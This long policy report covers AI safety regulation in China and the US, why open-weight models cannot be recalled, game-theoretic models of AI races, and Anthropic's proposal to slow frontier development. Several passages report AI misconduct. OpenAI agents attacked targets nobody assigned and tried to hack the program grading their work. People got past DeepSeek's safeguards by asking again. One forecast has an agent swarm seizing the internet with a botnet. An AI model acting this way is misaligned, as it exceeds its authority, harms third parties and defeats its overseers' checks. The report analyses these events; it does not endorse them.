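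A company's nationality only partly explains its grade, since xAI is American and also failed. Mistral, a French company subject to the EU's AI Act, scored lowest. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

Direct tests support the low grades. AISI found that people could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by asking again (ASPI, *AI Under Heaven—01*). The think tank that gave loss of control a fairly low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

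*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes Concordia AI's platform for tracking hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold by August. The platform also covers American developers, so this trend is not evidence about China alone.

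Chinese developers have become more careful about their models' hacking abilities since the summer. In August Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking features and held back the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety to delay an open release. Tencent later reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, and Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights.

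Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that data, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot announced the change eight days after the export proposal came out. That is too little time to train such a large model, so the company must have decided earlier, either on its own or because it knew what officials were planning.

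### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere, but Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if a Chinese official ordered it to. If it stopped hosting the model and took down the official download, other people would still have their copies. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that developers can't update or repair every copy of an open model. Z.ai made a similar admission about GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

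The problem also affects models that others build on the original. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Alibaba's Qwen. If someone found a dangerous flaw in DeepSeek V3, Beijing could not order Rakuten to fix its version.

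Governments still have some options after a model is released. The largest models need expensive hardware. Storing 3 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most criminals would have to rent those chips, so a government could tell the cloud companies it regulates to refuse them. This would work less well for smaller models, which people can run on their own hardware, or when the chips are rented from cloud companies in other countries.

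The most useful time to act is therefore before the weights come out. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights until later that month, which let it warn some organisations about flaws in their systems. A hospital that needs three months to install a repair would have had at most 17 days. The export proposal could give officials a formal chance to stop a release, though it exempts technology that is already public and offers "automatic licences" for open-source AI. Colville asks whether these licences will be more than extra paperwork. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

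Open-weight models can't be recalled, and this has benefits too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models hindered the work. No government could have withdrawn its copy during the investigation. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

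### Two opposite claims in Washington

China does regulate public chatbots. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules. Yet American policymakers often hear that China has little intention of regulating AI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in The Wire China. That claim is much better supported for severe risks, where China has few binding duties and there is no public sign of compulsory testing before release.

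Chinese developers have stayed within about four to ten months of the American frontier while going through compulsory approval at home. This suggests that approval before launch need not cripple an AI industry, though the companies might have moved faster without it. Trump, by contrast, has argued that stricter American regulation could let China pull ahead, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

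It is also only partly true that China regulates faster and better. Chinese agencies can issue narrow rules within months, but a general AI law has been in the works since 2023 and still does not exist. Three groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts. In April 2026, articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single law, which would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Whether China's rules are better depends on the risk. A parent worried about AI companions might prefer them. For the risk of an agent escaping its developer's control, TC260's framework offers useful ideas, but few that companies must follow.

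Written rules are an especially poor guide to how China will act, because officials have much discretion. Under the export proposal, they could choose which ranking decides the world's "top ten". They could approve a favoured company's model automatically, or use a vague phrase to delay another company's. Outsiders would have trouble telling a safety decision from a commercial or political one.

It is also hard to know what has already gone wrong in China. American developers announced several of their 2026 incidents publicly, whereas Chinese companies send their four-hour reports to a provincial regulator. Concordia AI publishes findings unfavorable to Chinese developers, but it belongs to TC260's safety group and needs to keep working in Beijing. Open weights partly offset this secrecy because foreign testers can examine a published model without permission, but they can't see what unreleased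 models have done on a developer's own network.

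## Does racing make developers less careful?

Competition probably makes AI developers less thorough in checking their models for dangers, at least when rivals are close. This matters because the US and Chinese governments both rely on developers to find most of those dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published policies that allow their precautions to depend on what competitors do. But most of the other evidence comes from mathematical models and one online experiment, and nobody has measured how much the race has reduced safety work.

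### Why a close race is more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

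A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s, and the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. This is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe win.
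- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning this way is worth about s − Δ.

Undercutting doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader will therefore choose the highest safety that keeps the follower from undercutting:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can hold safety at 0.4. If it tried 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4. The follower's payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader can only hold safety at 0.2, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer.

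Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that gain. If dropping every precaution would save a developer ten months, a two-month lead would be 0.2. If it would save only two months, the same lead would be 1, and the leader would have no need to cut any precautions. Nobody knows how much time AI companies would save this way, so the formula can't show whether the American lead of four to ten months is long enough to be safe.

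In the model, danger also rises with the number of teams. If the teams are bitter rivals (e = 1) with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. These percentages depend on made-up inputs, so only the direction of the change means much. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about leads with a different model. A large enough advantage lets one developer win while staying safe, but helping a weaker developer catch up can start a race to the bottom if safety greatly reduces performance.

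Both models assume that safety work slows a developer down. That is true of spending a month testing a finished AI system, but less true of making a system follow instructions more reliably, because customers want that too.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

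A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both teams know each other's capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. But when the teams are less hostile to each other, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. In their version, a higher score improves a country's chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

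P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A 0.2 lead in score gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 77 per cent if m is 6. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the leader always wins and the result is Δ/e, as before.

When luck matters more, a country gains less by cutting corners. Public information also becomes safer than private information, because countries often discover that they are far apart in the race and then compete less. In the example Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

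Two Cold War examples suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race. Sputnik had the opposite effect. In 1957 it showed Washington that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had allowed to lag.

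AI companies can also change their minds during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either company's models get too far ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is (λ):

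| Danger from racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and never lasting restraint |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not constant racing |

In these formulas, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can gain that benefit by slowing down alone. This range is wider when a rival's progress lowers profits more.

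Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. This could happen in practice, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview months before the public had anything similar. In a related result, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

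The real contest is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model than to a single race with one finish, and this is a reason to favour openness about what developers have built. But the companies in the model agree on how dangerous AI is. If one company's leaders think a disaster is very unlikely, they will see no reason to hold back, however open everybody is.

### What one company's caution is worth

An AI disaster could hurt every developer, so a company that speeds up bears only part of the added risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how large this effect might be, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much compute they could use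 to make models more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculated how much the companies would have to care about winning to race that fast. The useful result is that competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra danger, averaged across two methods of calculation, and the companies' disregard for harm to others accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, competition's share falls to 44 per cent.

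In this model, one company's caution achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. If all three companies in the model raised the share of compute they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent.

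Companies might race towards AGI even when they expect they would be better off if nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms do this if the market is large enough. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed.

### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under competitive pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them, and their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round.

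A Safe move took the company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more immediately, whatever the rival did. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, and if the two were level, they split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in six out of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

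Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often under both caps. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

The rules of the game may explain why the cap made so little difference. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 units. A player who instead chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it even under the 90 per cent cap. That single Unsafe move would be worth about 99 units on average.

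In further exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 otherwise). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

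Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people without one would have been more careful. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk too. That could make its leaders more careful if they care about those people, or less careful if they care mainly about their own losses. The result about rivals' moves fits the worry that carelessness spreads, but the researchers found it by looking through the data afterwards and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

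### What companies have changed

The most direct evidence is the companies' own conduct. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that month, describes automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower checks by experts.

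Faster testing isn't always worse, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated testing is less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to write a question about. OpenAI stopped covering persuasion in its safety framework and said it would address it in other ways, such as restricting political uses of its products. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change.

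Critics also objected to a new clause about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

- It would confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would announce the adjustment publicly.
- It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
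- It would keep its own safeguards more protective.

These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. The clause shows that the company planned for competitive pressure, but not that it has ever used the clause.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development from its safety policy. The original policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing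 development* reported.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the full argument. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model supports part of this argument, but every company can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

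Anthropic's remaining promise depends on its position in the race. If it builds a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Armstrong and his co-authors had predicted this pattern, in which the leader can be careful until a rival gets close. The promise covers only extremely advanced models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

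Some of the change was less dramatic than it looked. Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that Anthropic might revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to an insider's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, some of which outside experts will review. Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still acted carefully in one case, keeping Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability.

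A few people who left leading AI companies have issued public warnings. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in January 2025 that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face others who cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote more generally of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. People who resign and speak out are more worried than the average employee, and neither statement shows which tests, if any, a company skipped.

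### American rivals and Chinese rivals

Much of this pressure could exist without China, because the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American and compete for many of the same customers, investors and researchers. If close rivals cause the most corner-cutting, competition between these two companies should matter more day to day than competition with a Chinese developer several months behind.

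Chinese competition can still affect American schedules. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". An earlier release leaves less time for testing, though it doesn't have to mean less testing.

The companies' policies treat American and foreign competitors alike. OpenAI's clause applies to any frontier developer. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise would not apply if even one company in either country were careless.

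Enmity is probably higher between the countries than between the companies. Few OpenAI executives would call losing to Anthropic a disaster, but some American officials talk about a Chinese victory in nearly those terms. High enmity could offset some of the benefit of the longer American lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, finds that a country that is behind will hold off using a risky technology until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. The danger comes from a hostile country that is close behind. China's position may therefore become more dangerous as the gap closes, even if American companies behave no differently.

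The difference matters for policy because Congress could reduce the pressure between American companies by setting the same rules for all of them, but those rules would not directly affect Chinese developers.

Being behind doesn't always make a developer careless. Z.ai and Moonshot both took steps in 2026 to limit the hacking risk from their newest models while trying to catch up.

### What experts expect

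In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states racing for an advantage become more likely to release unsafe AI.

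The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower threshold.

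They were more hopeful about preventing harm from competitive dynamics than from some others. Even with practical precautions, they gave five other risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance for competitive dynamics between 5 and 10 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. The definition combines companies with states, so the survey can't show which kind of rivalry worried the experts more. The survey also isn't fully independent of the other research on races. Many of the paper's listed authors took part as experts, and the author list includes The Anh Han, who ran the experiment with Fernández Domingos, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long warned about race rhetoric.

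### When competition rewards care

Competition makes some products safer. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers to other airlines, and a company whose AI model deletes a customer's files may lose that customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy AI and pay for its failures. A hospital, for example, would want an AI model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, because the hospital would have to deal with the injured patients and the lawsuits. The paper finds that competition among the firms that buy AI generally leads to more investment in safety.

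This doesn't directly contradict the race models, which are about competition among developers. The paper's results also depend on no newcomer disrupting the market, but AI developers disrupt one another's business every few months. The paper finds that audits and fines could further increase investment in safety, but would make AI less profitable for the firms that use it and might slow its spread.

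In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected companies to invest less in responsible development when they were racing. But they thought other pressures could raise the minimum level of product safety to one that regulators and consumers would accept.

Market pressure works best at preventing failures that customers notice and that harm them. A bank will complain if a model gets its accounts wrong. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a power station, or to ask what the developer's unreleased models are doing. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own work, before any customer could have judged how safe it was.

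The Future of Life Institute's safety grades fit this explanation, since most developers scored better on current harms than on existential safety. The gap could exist because customers and regulators reward work on current harms. It could also exist because nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so every company would score badly on existential safety even without competitors.

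### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that companies have an incentive to cut corners when a rival is close, and that at least two of them have taken competitors into account in their safety policies. The evidence that this has made any released model more dangerous is much weaker. AI developers now do far more safety testing than they did in 2020, when they had fewer strong competitors, but their models are also far more capable and need more testing. A fair comparison would require knowing how carefully the same companies would have built the same models without a race, which no one can observe.

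Researchers could get closer to an answer with information developers already have. For each new model, a company could publish how many days its own staff and outside testers had to test it, which tests it dropped or postponed, and whether anyone asked for a delay. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter after a competitor's launch, and whether an American launch has more effect than a Chinese one. They would also need to know how much of the testing was automated. If testing time did not change when a rival got close, the case that racing makes developers less careful would be considerably weaker.

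## Can the United States use its lead to buy time for safety?

The United States could probably use its lead over China to gain several extra months for safety work. It could gain more than a year only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either by agreement or because they had less American work to copy. In the best-known proposal, made on 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, but by no more than the American lead allows.

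Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model and competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips he wants to restrict. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express pointed out.

### What Amodei proposed

In January Amodei had described slowing AI as fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind:

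- AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
- During the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

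The first reason has some outside support, because METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Amodei gives no calculation in the essay for his forecast about the internet.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks the risk could be greatly reduced by an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability.

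His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
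3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as writing in his essay that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. He argues that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies had avoided. If those risks did not materialise, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he wants to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and improve security at AI companies.

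In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without people. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### How others replied

Several of Amodei's competitors agreed with him. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research. In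 *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take the letter seriously. They don't call for an immediate slowdown, but they want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

President Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said the United States must keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying Americans should not fear AI but that it carried risks.

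David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company from newer rivals. He wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening, the company could slow down without anybody's permission. That is true, but one company slowing down achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors can carry on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

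A speed limit would restrict the leading company first and let others catch up, so it is an odd way to protect that company, although a small newcomer could still struggle with the cost of evaluators and audits. Anthropic would benefit more clearly from the measures against China, which would hold back cheaper competitors even if no American company slowed down. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argued for a protected lead four months before Amodei proposed slowing down. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the measures wrong, but a government could adopt them and never get the slowdown.

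China's foreign ministry objected to how Amodei wrote about the country, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the lead is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023. Let a be the speed of American progress and c the speed of Chinese progress, each as a share of its present pace. If the two countries now advance equally fast, then:

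months until the lead is gone = 7 / (c − a)

extra months for safety = (1 − a) × 7 / (c − a)

If American developers work at half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead lasts 14 months. In that time, American models advance as much as they would have in seven months at full speed, so safety researchers gain seven extra months.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until the lead is gone | Extra months for safety |
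|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | Full | 70 | 7 |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

As long as China keeps its full pace, the extra time for safety work equals the length of the American lead, however sharply American developers slow down. A complete stop provides that time sooner, which would help if a disaster were close. A gentle slowdown spreads it over years and lets researchers study newer models.

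Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but a seven-month lead cannot provide that unless China also slows down. If American developers worked at half speed, they could gain 12 months before losing their lead only if China slowed to about 79 per cent of its present pace. To gain 24 months, they would need China to slow to about 65 per cent.

The numbers in the table also apply only if the United States uses its whole lead. If it kept three months in reserve, it would gain only four months. The size of the lead is also uncertain, with careful estimates ranging from four to ten months. A government that counted on ten months but had only four would fall behind six months earlier than it expected. It might not notice right away, because outsiders learn how far China has come only when a strong new Chinese model appears.

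### What changes if Chinese developers depend on copying

The arithmetic leaves out that Chinese developers get part of their speed from following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers can distill American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old.

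IFP, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about six and a half months. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk also counts the other kinds of drafting and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting.

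The evidence for these figures is thin. IFP based its estimate of distillation partly on a few experiments by DeepSeek, and estimates of the US compute advantage vary widely. Kahl's shares of world compute imply that US companies have seven times as much as Chinese companies, while CBN's *Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win* puts the ratio at 30 or 40 to one. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Ratios of seven and 40 would then imply leads of about nine and 17 months without copying.

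Copying matters because it makes China's speed depend on America's. Suppose, as an extreme case, that China could only copy, and always reproduced an American model seven months after its release. If American developers halved their speed, China's would halve seven months later. The gap in ability would shrink to three and a half months of progress at the old speed, but China would never overtake the United States.

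Chinese developers also do a lot of original work, so the answer is somewhere between this case and the table. A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that China would have to make up the full 13 or 14 months by itself before it could pass the United States. American developers working at half speed would then gain 13 or 14 months instead of seven. This is probably too high, because Chinese developers would keep whatever they had already learned by copying.

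ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to limit the inputs to companies' research, such as compute. If each doubling of compute puts developers about three months ahead, those that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. But they would also reach dangerous capabilities only about three months later, so each month of delay would use up as much of the lead as in any other slowdown. The advantage is that companies could use the other half of their chips for safety research.

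The second way is close to Musk's suggestion that companies keep building but release their models later. If drafting is worth six months to China and American companies hold models back for an extra six, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real American lead and perhaps widen it. It would also give testers more time and hospitals longer to repair their software. But it would do little about either danger that changed Amodei's mind, because AI would still speed up AI research inside the companies, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal work.

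Rapid American progress also helps China progress, because China can copy it. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi goes further and argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety draws other companies into racing on both.

### Whether chip controls have held the lead

A slowdown would have to last a year or two to be much use, and the controls supporting it would have to last at least as long. The United States has not kept its controls steady since 2022.

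| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A stricter test for chips, and more countries and machines covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | End of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, before anyone had enforced it | Looser |
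| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| November 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies suspended for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia can sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Many of the early changes to US export controls closed gaps in earlier rules. The 2022 controls partly depended on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections but much the same processing power. In 2023 officials replaced that test with one based on a chip's processing power relative to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. They also required licences for chip exports to 43 countries, to stop companies from using them to route chips to China. The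 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

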